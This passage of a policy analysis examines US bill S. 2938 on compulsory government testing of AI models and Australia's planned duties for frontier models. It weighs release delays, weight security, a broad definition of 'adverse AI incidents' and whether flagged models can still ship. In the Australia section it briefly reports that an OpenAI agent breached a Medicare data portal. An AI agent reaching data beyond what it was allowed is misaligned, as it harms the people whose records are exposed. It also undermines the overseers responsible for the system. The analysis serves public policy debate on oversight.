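The first objection to S. 2938 is that it could delay the release of useful models. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes a similar objection to approval schemes in general, arguing that they slow progress. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish testing a model and does not say whether the developer must wait for the report before release. If the department were slow, the public could lose months of access to a useful model. An ordinary approval scheme would at least stop some dangerous releases, but under this bill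 the developer could release the model whatever the report said.

Handing over weights and training data also gives thieves another place to steal them from. The programme would hold material from every leading developer, so a breach there could do more damage than a breach at any one company. The bill provides for classified testing, which helps, but it sets no specific security standard.

The bill's definition of what to test for is also too broad. The department would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction" or deviates from its operators' rules. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when someone asked for 200. Nearly every model, safe or dangerous, would behave this way, so flagging a model for it would hardly change the estimate of how dangerous that model is. The department could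 avoid this problem by reporting serious incidents separately, but the bill doesn't require this.

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could object that the bill is too weak. Alfour complained that under voluntary testing, no rule requires action after a worrying result, and S. 2938 would make testing compulsory without adding one. The bill itself would stop few dangerous releases, so much of its value depends on whether it makes a stronger law more or less likely. The MIRI analysis predicts that it will prepare the way for one. The plan for permanent oversight gives that prediction some support, because it would put a licensing proposal before Congress. But Congress could ignore the plan and cite the programme as proof that it had already acted.

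The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Australia's unfinished rule

Australia's government announced a set of national AI standards in July 2026, in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*. On 10 November it added duties for the most advanced models, after an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal. The breach happened in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

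The proposed rules would require companies to manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation of their models, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. Officials told Information Age that the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refused.

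The announcement did not include a draft law, a start date or a definition of which models it covers. In July the government expected to bring the standards to parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *govt to introduce ai data centre laws in policy pivot*. The drafters still have to decide what happens after an evaluation. If the law only requires companies to allow a test, it will resemble S. 2938, and a company could release a model that the test flagged. The duty to manage serious risks could go further, but only if the regulator is allowed to treat a flag as evidence that a company has breached that duty.

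A government review of the Medicare incident recommended considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" for companies whose models do harm that they failed to take reasonable steps to stop. This could also make companies take flags seriously, because a prosecutor could use an ignored flag against them. But a clean result would help a company's defence, which would give companies a reason to prefer lenient testers. Testing by an independent institute with its own methods would limit this problem, provided the court also considered how likely the test was to have found the danger.

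The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set skill requirements for the people who test high-risk models, and its chief executive asked where those people were in the plan.
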